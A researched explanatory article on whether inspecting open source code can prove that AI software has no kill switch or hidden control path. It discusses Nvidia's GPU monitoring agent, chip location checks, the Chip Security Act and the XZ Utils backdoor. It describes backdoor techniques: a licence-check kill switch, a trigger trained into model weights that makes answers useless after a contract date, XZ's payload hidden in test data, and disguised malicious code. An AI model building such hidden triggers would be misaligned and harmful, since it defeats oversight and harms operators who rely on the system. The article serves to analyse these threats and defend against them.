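# Can open source code show that AI software has no kill switch or hidden control path?

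## What a hidden control path is, and what an inspection would have to show

Open-source software has source code, the human-readable text of a program, that anyone may read, change and share. Public bodies and vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that this lets customers and regulators check a product for a hidden kill switch, which would let the vendor or another outsider turn it off. The argument matters most to buyers of "sovereign" AI, which depends as little as possible on foreign companies and governments. Source code is only one part of an AI product, so whether the argument holds depends first on what the product consists of.

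### The parts of an AI platform

A hospital might run an AI assistant on its own servers. When a doctor types a question, a program finds relevant passages in the hospital's documents and sends them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. Bayes Impact's *Sovereign AI for public services* describes a platform of this type, which the nonprofit builds for employment agencies and hospitals.

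The vendor's programmers write the platform's source code, and a compiler, itself a program, translates it into a binary, the machine-readable file that runs. Much AI software is written in Python, which an interpreter executes from the text, but the interpreter is also a binary. The platform also has dependencies, meaning outside software that it needs in order to build or run. Bayes Impact's platform relies on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Other dependencies are common across the industry. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025), a Linux Foundation survey report, found that 71% of organisations building customised AI used PyTorch, a library for training and running models, and 58% used Kubernetes, which spreads programs over many machines. Each of these has further dependencies.

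All this runs on the operating system, which relies on firmware, the software stored in devices such as network cards, disks and graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

Unlike ordinary code, the language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Bayes Impact's engineers run Gemma 4 27B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B, whose names give the approximate number of weights, 27 and 24 billion. Both are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights, though usually not the training data or the full training code. A programmer can read the code that loads and runs a model, but cannot read the weights in the same way.

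Many customers have none of these parts. In a hosted service, the vendor runs everything on its own machines, and the customer sends questions over a network. Even if the vendor publishes its code, the customer cannot directly see what those machines are running.

### Hidden and disclosed controls

A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the operator disable a system, or that disables it when a preset condition occurs. A backdoor is an undisclosed way past a system's normal protections, or an undisclosed behaviour triggered by a secret input. A hidden control path is the broadest of the three terms and means any undisclosed way for an outside party to command, alter or disable a system, including a hidden kill switch.

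In politics, "kill switch" also means the power to shut down dangerous AI, which lawmakers want to have. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize such proposals for not making clear who would use the power and when. Public law would create this kind of switch, so nobody would need to search the code to learn that it exists.

Vendors also have a good deal of openly disclosed control over ordinary commercial software. Automatic updates replace the program with a new version, licence expiry stops it on an agreed date, and account suspension locks a customer out of a hosted service. Telemetry reports usage to the vendor over a connection that could in principle carry instructions the other way. Any of these can hurt a customer as badly as a secret switch could, but the customer knows about them and can refuse them, negotiate over them or keep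 a substitute ready.

A company can cut off every customer through controls that are not hidden, as a shut-off in June 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the American AI company received an export control order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and announced this the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. Reading source code would not have warned anyone, because Anthropic could switch the models off by virtue of running the machines.

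Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the European alarm that followed overblown. Reiners argues that Washington used export controls because it had no other tool available, and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. That may well be right about motive, but Washington could still cut off access, and a hospital that depends on a hosted model has to plan for that.

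### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that people can audit open source code for hidden controls has a strong version, that inspecting the source code proves there are none, and a weaker one, that inspection makes them easier to find.

Bayes Impact comes close to the strong form when it says that the institution hosts the model itself and that "the code is open so their teams can verify exactly what it does". Gerosa and colleagues likewise write that open source "eliminates the black box problem" of commercial AI, because organisations can examine and understand every component they run.

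Public bodies tend to be more careful. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) says open source can contribute to cybersecurity because public source code "enables independent inspection, audit and vulnerability detection". The Commission adds that this helps only to the extent that the public does inspect the code, and that attackers can search the same code for weaknesses, notably with AI. In a blog post on that strategy, the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, says security is better because "many independent eyes inspect the code". *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), another reply to the Commission's plans, argues that closed systems make security "a matter of faith in a brand".

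A thorough check of a program requires, at a minimum, access to its source code. *Transparente Software* (2000), a paper by a working group of German data protection authorities (the Arbeitskreis Technische und organisatorische Datenschutzfragen), gives the technical reason. An examiner who has only the binary can translate it back into something like source code, but the result is hard to read because the compiler has rearranged the program for the machine and discarded the names and comments that explained it. The source need not be public, though. The paper also describes how a vendor can keep its source closed and show it only to a restricted circle of specialists, who then certify the product.

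Gerosa and colleagues surveyed 233 people in May and June 2025 about what matters for achieving sovereign AI. Of those who answered the question, 79% rated the ability to inspect and modify code "very important" and another 19% "somewhat important", while 84% rated access to model weights and architecture "very important". Asked to pick up to three benefits of open source, 69% chose transparency and auditability, with 80% choosing it in Europe and 55% in the United States. The sample is small, and the survey comes from the Linux Foundation, which exists to promote open source. The figures also measure how much people value being able to inspect code, not whether they actually inspect it. Among respondents whose organisations were building AI with open-source components, 35% named a lack of technical expertise as an obstacle.

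### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An inspector can show that a hidden control exists by finding one, but to show that none exists, they have to rule out every possible path in every component, for every input and every date.

Testing alone cannot rule out a hidden control path. Suppose that a program shuts down when it receives one particular code of sixteen letters and digits. There are about eight million billion billion such codes, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 250 million years to try them all. Someone reading the source code can spot the line that compares the input with a secret value, however rare the value is. But a control path can also look like a mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a message, which lets an outsider who knows about it take over the machine. To exclude all hidden control, the inspector would have to rule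 out every exploitable error as well as every deliberate control function.

A theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits how well any automated tool could rule out a hidden control path. It applies to questions about what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have a particular behaviour and others lack it, no single test can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

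No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a working kill switch. For any program P that only calculates, someone could write a new program that runs P to the end and then waits for an outsider's command to shut down. The new program has a working kill switch exactly when P finishes, so a perfect detector could be used to determine whether any such P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can do that.

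Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about individual programs. If a program has twenty lines, never opens a network connection, never reads the clock and always stops after a fixed number of steps, a patient reader can prove that it obeys no outside command. Tools can do similar work on larger programs, provided that they may sometimes return no verdict or reject harmless code. Specialists call this formal verification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes it as the search for mathematical proof that a technical claim is true "subject to certain assumptions". A proof about a kill switch depends heavily on the assumptions that the compiler translates faithfully, that the hardware behaves as its maker describes, and that the property proved is the one the buyer is worried about. For example, a proof that the program never halts on command would not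 rule out a command that makes it give wrong answers.

Most claims about AI products are weaker than this. Brundage and colleagues define a "verifiable claim" as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. "This platform has no hidden control path" meets that definition. Code review, in which people or tools read source code to find faults or malicious functions, can raise or lower the claim's likelihood, but that is not enough to establish the strong claim.

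### Six conditions, and a licence check

For an inspection of source code to prove that an AI platform has no hidden control path, six things have to be true:

1. The published source code is clean.
2. Reviewers would notice if it were not.
3. The running binary came from that source.
4. The inspection covers everything beneath and beside the program, including dependencies, compilers, the operating system, firmware and any outside server it consults.
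5. The weights hold no trigger, that is, no input or condition that sets off a hidden behaviour.
6. Later updates and terms do not change the answer.

The German working group had most of this list in 2000, before anybody had reason to worry about weights. An invented example shows how the conditions come apart. Suppose that the hospital's platform runs these three lines every night:

```
reply = ask_licence_server(customer_id)
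if reply != "valid":
    stop_service()
```

The contract provides for licence expiry, so the hospital expects the assistant to stop if the hospital fails to pay. But the code stops the assistant whenever the vendor's server sends any reply other than "valid", or no reply at all. The vendor can therefore stop the assistant even if the hospital has paid in full, and so can anyone able to block the hospital's connection to the server.

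If these three lines are in the published source, the first condition fails, and an inspection can show that it does. The inspector needs the contract as well as the code, because the same lines would be a disclosed control if the vendor had reserved the right to stop the service at will and warned that a lost connection would also stop it.

The second condition depends on people. A reviewer may recognise a licence check, which thousands of products have, and not ask what happens when the server doesn't respond. Or nobody may review the code at all. The Arbeitskreis pointed out that publishing source code does not guarantee a review, and that a backdoor in open code can go unnoticed for a long time. Adriana Groh, who heads Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder of open-source maintenance, told the German parliament in *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für die Öffentliche Anhörung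 “Open Source”* (2024) that openness lowers the risk of hidden backdoors, but that access to the source does not by itself guarantee extra security. She cites a 2022 industry analysis in which 81% of the codebases examined contained at least one vulnerability that was already publicly known. If known faults survive in open code, a lack of reports is only modest evidence that it has no unknown ones.

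The vendor could delete the three lines from the public code, keep them in a private copy, and build the shipped binary from that copy. Reviewers of the public code would correctly report that it is clean, but the assistant would still stop on command. The Arbeitskreis recommended that a trustworthy body check the source, build the binary from it and distribute both under a digital signature. Users would then have to trust that body instead of the vendor. With a reproducible build, anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary, so outsiders can check for themselves that the shipped binary matches the public source.

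Someone other than the vendor can also put an equivalent check into a dependency, the compiler, the operating system or a GPU's firmware, and the platform's own source will still match its binary. A statement about one open component, such as Nvidia's GPU monitoring agent, therefore has to be read together with what is known about the software and hardware around it. That includes the licence server, whose code determines who counts as "valid" and which runs on a machine the hospital never sees. The Arbeitskreis thought that a comprehensive assurance would require checking all the tools, the hardware and the whole operating environment, and doubted that anyone could manage the effort.

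The fifth version of the check is trained into the model's weights and has no lines of code. Platforms commonly tell the model today's date along with the user's question. A vendor could train the model to give vague and useless answers whenever that date falls after the end of the hospital's contract. Even with the source of every program on its servers and binaries that match, the hospital would not find the check. Having the weights still helps, because the hospital can test the model as often as it likes, including with future dates. But it would have to think of trying future dates, and a vendor could choose a less obvious trigger.

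An inspection applies only to the version inspected, and the vendor can add the three lines in the next update. The Arbeitskreis observed that a patch invalidates a certificate, so at least part of the work has to be repeated each time, slowly and at some cost. An open-source licence gives partial protection. Groh explains that a vendor cannot retroactively close software that it has released under an approved licence, although later versions and add-ons can be proprietary. The hospital may therefore keep the inspected version or pay someone else to maintain it, but without maintenance it gets no security fixes. If the inspected version already contains the three lines, the vendor doesn't need an update. It can stop the assistant by changing one record on its own server, without any change to the hospital's copy.

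## Nvidia's open-source GPU monitoring agent

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the GPUs used for AI, has published the source code of a monitoring program, or agent. Data centre operators install the agent alongside their GPUs, and it reports the GPUs' condition to Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia service. Nvidia presents the open code as a way for customers to check what the agent does. It published the code while under pressure from Chinese officials, who feared that the American government could control its chips, and from American lawmakers concerned that smugglers were taking the chips to China.

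### From the H20 dispute to an open agent

In summer 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, questioned Nvidia about the H20, a GPU the company had designed to comply with US export controls for sale to Chinese customers. Members of the US Congress had recently proposed that exported AI chips reveal their location. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, such proposals led the regulator to ask whether Nvidia's products had backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security features.

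Nvidia answered in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its main argument was that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could also exploit. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for government access. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could have let others tamper with it. Nvidia did not object to features like "find my phone", because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

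All this gives Nvidia a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a company that had built one would publish the same denial. The post also included nothing that the Chinese regulator could inspect.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. It planned to open the source code of the service's agent, "providing transparency and auditability", which would let outsiders inspect that part of the service. Nvidia said the service was meant to keep data centres running well by spotting overheating, wasted power and failing parts. It added that the software could not modify a GPU's configuration, and that Nvidia GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

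The Reuters story in The Standard, from the same month, reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated technology that could indicate which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official said the monitoring software would estimate the location from how long signals took to travel to and from Nvidia's servers. This does not contradict the blog post, which denied only the presence of tracking hardware, but a customer who read only the post would be unlikely to guess that the new service could locate a chip.

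The agent's code was public by March 2026, and in May Nvidia made the service generally available for free. In its announcement, Nvidia again said the agent was open source "for auditability".

### The layers beneath the agent

According to *Architecture*, a page of Nvidia's documentation for the agent, information about the GPU passes through the driver, a library called NVML and a management program called DCGM before it reaches the agent. Outsiders can read much more of some of these layers than of others.

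| Layer | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Collects readings and sends them to Nvidia | Public |
| GPUd | Supplies the monitoring code on which Nvidia built the agent | Public |
| DCGM | Gathers health and performance data from the GPUs | Public in part |
| Driver, including NVML | Lets the operating system and other programs use the GPU | Public in part |
| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the chip from inside | Not public |
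| Fleet Intelligence cloud service | Stores and analyses what the agent sends | Not public |

The agent's README file, which Nvidia (2026) published with version 0.3.4, covers the top two rows. It puts the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and names GPUd as the project the agent builds on.

DCGM's open-source status is less clear. Nvidia's May announcement counted it among the company's "open source solutions", and much of its code is public. But Nvidia's *RPM Installation* requires a package named "datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary", so an operator who follows the instructions installs some closed code along with the open agent. Reading the agent's code will not show what the closed code does.

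The driver is also only partly open. Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code for its kernel modules, the part that runs inside the Linux operating system. These modules need Nvidia's own libraries, including NVML, and matching firmware, both of which Nvidia supplies as binaries. On recent chips, the firmware runs on a small processor inside the GPU and does much of the work that the driver once did. Publishing the kernel modules made the driver easier to inspect, but some of the functions that a suspicious buyer would most like to read remain closed.

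The agent gets every temperature and load reading through the firmware and the driver, so it can report only what they provide. If the firmware contained a function that shut the GPU down on a secret signal, that function would not have to appear in the data the agent receives. An agent that passed on every reading accurately would still report a healthy chip until the chip stopped.

Nvidia offers a check on the firmware through remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software a machine has loaded. The agent collects this report from the GPU, daily or on demand, and sends it to an Nvidia service. Nvidia says the service compares the report with reference values that the company produces when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. A pass is useful evidence that nobody has altered the firmware since Nvidia issued it, but it cannot show that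 the firmware had no hidden function when issued, because Nvidia supplies the signing certificates, the reference values and the verdict.

The firmware check also does not cover the H20, the chip that started the dispute. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and the H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation. The agent can monitor Hopper chips but cannot verify their firmware this way.

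### What a reader of the agent's code can settle

Reading the code can establish what data the agent collects. The README lists the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, load, memory and error events, as well as processor, disk and network use and the state of the drivers and other supporting software. Nvidia's *Usage*, the manual for the agent's commands, adds details such as the machine's identifier and its network interfaces. None of this includes the content of a computation, so if the hospital's AI assistant ran on these GPUs, the agent would report how heavily they were used but not what the doctors asked. Load and power figures can still be sensitive, because they may reveal when a company is training a model.

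The code can also show where the data goes. To enrol a machine, the operator gives the agent the service's web address and a key. The agent exchanges the key for a token and stores it with the addresses it will send data to. The "unenroll" command deletes the token and addresses, after which the agent exports nothing to Nvidia. In an offline mode, the agent writes its readings to local files instead. An operator can therefore compare what the code appears to collect with what it actually collects, and watch the network for connections to addresses that the code does not account for.

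Whether the agent accepts remote commands matters most for a kill switch, and Nvidia's documentation doesn't describe any such commands. The functions that the agent offers to other programs only return health states, measurements, events and details of the machine. By default, only programs on the same machine can call these functions, and the operator has to deliberately allow access from the network. Nvidia also calls the agent "read-only".

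Outsiders can test Nvidia's documentation against the agent's source code. The agent receives some replies from Nvidia's servers, such as the token. A reviewer would follow each reply through the code to see whether it could make the agent run a command, change a setting or download a new program. The reviewer would also have to check the parts of GPUd that the agent uses and its other dependencies. A competent team could manage this, and if they found no such path, that would be good evidence about the version they reviewed.

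An operator needs administrator rights to use the agent's default channel, which suggests that the agent itself runs with those rights. If so, "read-only" describes only how the current code behaves, and the operating system would not stop a later version from changing the machine. But according to the documentation, operators update the agent by installing the new package themselves, so they can read each version's code first. Nvidia also provides instructions for building the agent from source, so operators don't have to trust the ready-made package.

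Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the agent, and Nvidia cites none in its announcements. The public record shows only that Nvidia documents no remote-command function and that outsiders can inspect the code for one.

### How signal delay gives away a location

The code of the agent can say little about how Nvidia works out where a chip is. The method rests on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server sends a message to the chip and measures the time until the answer arrives. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance:

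```
distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2
```

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), or about 200 in an optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer 6 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 900 kilometres away, because the signal must travel both ways. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

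The method can confirm that a chip is near an approved place but cannot prove that it has been smuggled, because an operator can add delay but cannot remove it. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds may come from Shenzhen or from a machine next door with a slow connection. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar point in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), saying that location checks would separate the chips that are very likely in the right place from those that deserve an investigation.

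Fist expected the method to identify roughly the right country. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of location checks by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To confirm a location that precisely over fibre, the answer would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, so this precision depends on having servers close to the approved data centres.

A smuggler could also leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its answer with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Nvidia's version therefore relies on the security features that its GPUs already use for attestation, so the result depends on closed firmware.

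Nvidia may be able to estimate a machine's location without any code in the agent that mentions location. One of the addresses the agent stores is for obtaining a nonce, a random number used once so that nobody can pass off an old attestation report as a new one. Nvidia's servers could time this kind of exchange without any special code in the agent. They also receive the internet address each message comes from, which is often enough to guess the country. Someone reading the agent's code can list everything it sends, but the conclusions Nvidia draws from that data depend on software in Nvidia's data centres.

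The same is true of what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. Nvidia said in its May announcement that the service will continuously gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all its customers to predict failures. Company practice determines whether Nvidia really separates those signals from the customers' names, how long it keeps them and who else may see them. Nvidia has also published a second open-source program, for retrieving fleet data from the service, and a formal description of the requests that the service accepts. These show customers how to request their data, but not what else happens to it within the service.

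### From optional to required

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had previously been optional. The tool would let these providers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

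Nvidia had recently been reluctant to connect the tool with smuggling. *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the magazine asked in October whether the software could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly and sent a statement calling the diversion of its products "insignificant". In November, the press reported that restricted chips had reached China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was summoned to Congress. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's judgement that the new measures were a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help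 detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

No one could have foreseen this by reviewing the code. Someone who had read every line of the agent on 29 November could have correctly reported that an operator was free to remove it. A day later, that was no longer true for a neocloud in Malaysia or France, even though Nvidia had not needed to change any code. The "unenroll" command may work exactly as before, but a provider that uses it now breaks a rule of its main supplier. This case fails the last of the six conditions for the strong claim, that later updates and terms do not change the answer.

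Nvidia names no penalty for refusing the tool in its paragraph on it, and it hardly needs one, since companies that rent out its GPUs depend on it for their next delivery. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had just begun to require licences for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Rudometkin worried about another hurdle for honest customers, but said that if promising to use the tool helped to get approval, "we're going to do it". The rental companies' own customers have even less choice. For example, a hospital that rents GPUs from a European provider would have its machines enrolled without being asked.

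None of this makes the agent a hidden control path, since Nvidia announced the requirement publicly and the documented agent cannot switch off a GPU. But in 2025 Nvidia defended such software as optional and under the user's control, and the agent is no longer optional for these providers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. According to the official record of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), eight representatives from both parties, led by Republican Bill Huizenga, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions a voice vote, while The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), records 42 votes to none.

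The bill then became a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for it and related chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December negotiators released a text of the defence bill that includes it. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the text was going to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

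Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June, shows how the law would work, though the negotiated text may differ in detail. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. After that, advanced AI chips for data centres could be exported only with a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be an on-site inspection, a periodic declaration by a trusted company, or a signal-delay check through a "trusted landmark server". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a self-described non-lawyer, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

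Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A neighbouring clause applies the same rule to any location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

The bill's June wording states that the act does not direct Commerce to demand a kill switch. It does not prohibit Nvidia or anyone else from building one, and another clause leaves the department's powers under other laws untouched. The wording is weaker than the description from CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill and writes that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

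The campaign group makes a stronger argument when it says that a location check is not in itself a backdoor or a kill switch. The chip's owner would know about the check, the chip would keep working even if moved to a forbidden country, and the check would not read the data that the chip processes. These points follow from what a location check is, but they do not rule out that a particular piece of firmware contains something else as well, which was the Chinese regulator's worry. The group says that the software "would be transparent", but the June text does not require the vendor to publish it.

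The group also plays down the risk of government surveillance, arguing that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only of evidence of diversion or tampering. But Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to require companies to supply that information.

Opponents doubt that the technology is ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade associations have pointed out that many data centres have no outside connection, so their chips could not answer a server. CAIS Action Fund replies that such sites could use inspections or declarations, and that prototypes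 already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia now offers its own location-verification tool, on a service that covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes it hard to argue that verifying location is infeasible.

The security objection is stronger. A required reporting channel gives attackers another target, and if they stole the signing keys or took over the landmark servers, they could falsify locations on a large scale. Software experts have said that Nvidia could build location checks without compromising its products' security, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. Under Huizenga's text, before Commerce requires any stronger mechanisms, it must assess whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities.

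### Foster's plan for operating licences

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, is one of the sponsors of the Chip Security Act but wants to go further than the bill, which covers only the tracking of chips after their sale. In a May 2025 interview with Reuters, he said he wanted both to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls, though he conceded that the second would be technically more complex.

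In November 2026 Foster returned to the second aim and told MIT Technology Review about a plan to introduce stricter legislation in the new year. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, operators of advanced GPUs would need a licence, and a chip could not connect until someone had verified it. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account. That account concerned the location rules, not the licences.

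An operating licence of this kind would be a kill switch, because any chip without a valid one would stop working. It would work much like the licence check that stopped the hospital's assistant in the invented example, except that it would stop the hardware that every program runs on, and the US government would decide who counted as "valid". The switch would not be hidden, since anyone could read about it in the statute. But the code would probably have to run in the GPU's firmware to be hard to remove. As long as Nvidia keeps that firmware closed, a foreign buyer could not check that a missing licence was the only trigger.

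## The XZ Utils backdoor and what code review misses

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing data, and almost every Linux system includes its library, liblzma. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on the library directly or indirectly. In February 2024 a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, released a version with a backdoor. Anyone could read the source code, but nobody who read it reported the backdoor.

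### Two years of useful work

The maintainer used the name Jia Tan, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs the story from public emails and code changes. Jia Tan sent a first small patch in October 2021, when Lasse Collin was maintaining XZ alone. In 2022 several people with no visible history in other projects complained that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. The people complaining may well have been the attacker under other names. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 also published releases.

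Most of Jia Tan's work was ordinary and useful. Code review in a small project is mostly maintainers checking what outsiders submit, so once the attacker became a maintainer, hardly anyone was left to check the attacker's changes.

### The repository and the release archive

Projects like XZ publish their source code in two places. The repository holds the current code and a record of every change to it. For each new version, a maintainer also uploads a release archive, which Linux distributions often use to build their packages. The archive usually contains files that the repository lacks, because a tool generates part of the build scripts (the instructions for compiling the program) when the maintainer prepares the release. The two therefore normally differ, and few people examined the differences.

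Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains, most of the malicious code was in the repository, inside a pair of compressed files disguised as test data. A compression project needs strange and damaged files to test its programs, and a reader who opened one would see only meaningless bytes. Only the release archive contained the altered build script, which extracted the hidden code and added it to the library when a distribution built its package. Compiling the library from the repository therefore produced a copy without the backdoor.

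On some distributions, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely, indirectly loads liblzma. The added code checked login attempts for a command signed with the attacker's secret key. If it found one, the server would run the command without a valid login. Everyone else could log in as usual. Testers could not have triggered this hidden control path because they could not produce the signature.

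A hospital that runs its own AI assistant also runs an SSH server. Its engineers could have read every line of the AI platform's code without finding the backdoor, which was in a dependency of the operating system.

### A slow login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was running speed tests on a development version of Debian when SSH logins began to use too much processor time. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory mistakes. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the malicious code came from the XZ project itself, as he reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

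Freund published this on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release and 20 days after the second. By then, the backdoor had reached development versions of several distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

Freund also considered whether someone had broken into the maintainer's computer, but thought this the less likely explanation because the same account had discussed supposed "fixes" for the errors on several mailing lists. Delalande (2024), replying the same day, hoped that recent Linux kernel patches involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. Anyone could look up those patches because the kernel's developers also work in public.

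Critics of open source can fairly say that openness failed. The test files and the altered script were public for weeks, and packagers at several distributions handled them without reporting a problem. Defenders can point out that Freund, who did not work on XZ, could trace the delay through the library to the build script without needing permission. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product would have had to report it to the vendor, perhaps to the insider responsible.

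Enyedi also describes a comparable attack on a closed product. Attackers put malicious code into updates of Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded them. The first of these updates went out in March 2020. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the code that December while investigating a break-in on its own network. The XZ backdoor was found sooner, after five weeks rather than nine months, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

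In both cases, the investigators started from something odd on a running system. Public source code helped Freund find the cause quickly once he had a reason to look, but no one had become suspicious from reading the code. If the attacker's code had been faster, it might well have reached the stable versions. XZ is therefore good evidence that openness speeds up an investigation, but much weaker evidence that code review will prompt one. Rebuilding the package from the same archive would not have helped, because the archive contained the backdoor.

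### How much human reviewers find

In a 2013 experiment reported in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. More experienced developers were not reliably better, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. In a simulation based on these results, about 15 reviewers were needed for a 95% chance of finding all seven.

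These reviewers had an easier task than someone checking for a hidden kill switch. The program was small, and its flaws were of well-known types that nobody had disguised. An attacker can build a kill switch in a form that reviewers are not looking for.

The Underhanded C Contest, first held in 2005, asked entrants to write short programs in the language C that looked honest but did something malicious, preferably in a way that would pass for a mistake if anyone noticed. The 2015 contest imagined two countries verifying nuclear disarmament with a program they had both inspected. The program compared radiation readings from a warhead with a reference, and entrants had to make it accept a fake warhead. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, two files used the same name for different number types. One file stored the readings as 64-bit numbers and the other read them as 32-bit numbers, so the program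 compared garbled values, although each file looked reasonable on its own. The contest did not measure how often reviewers miss such tricks, since the judges knew that every entry contained one.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something similar on real reviewers by sending patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers under invented names. Each patch appeared to fix a small fault but was meant to introduce a vulnerability. Their paper presented the experiment as evidence that such patches can get past review. But in 2021 the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board examined the five patches it could identify and concluded that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty one. The board found that the one patch they accepted was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were changing.

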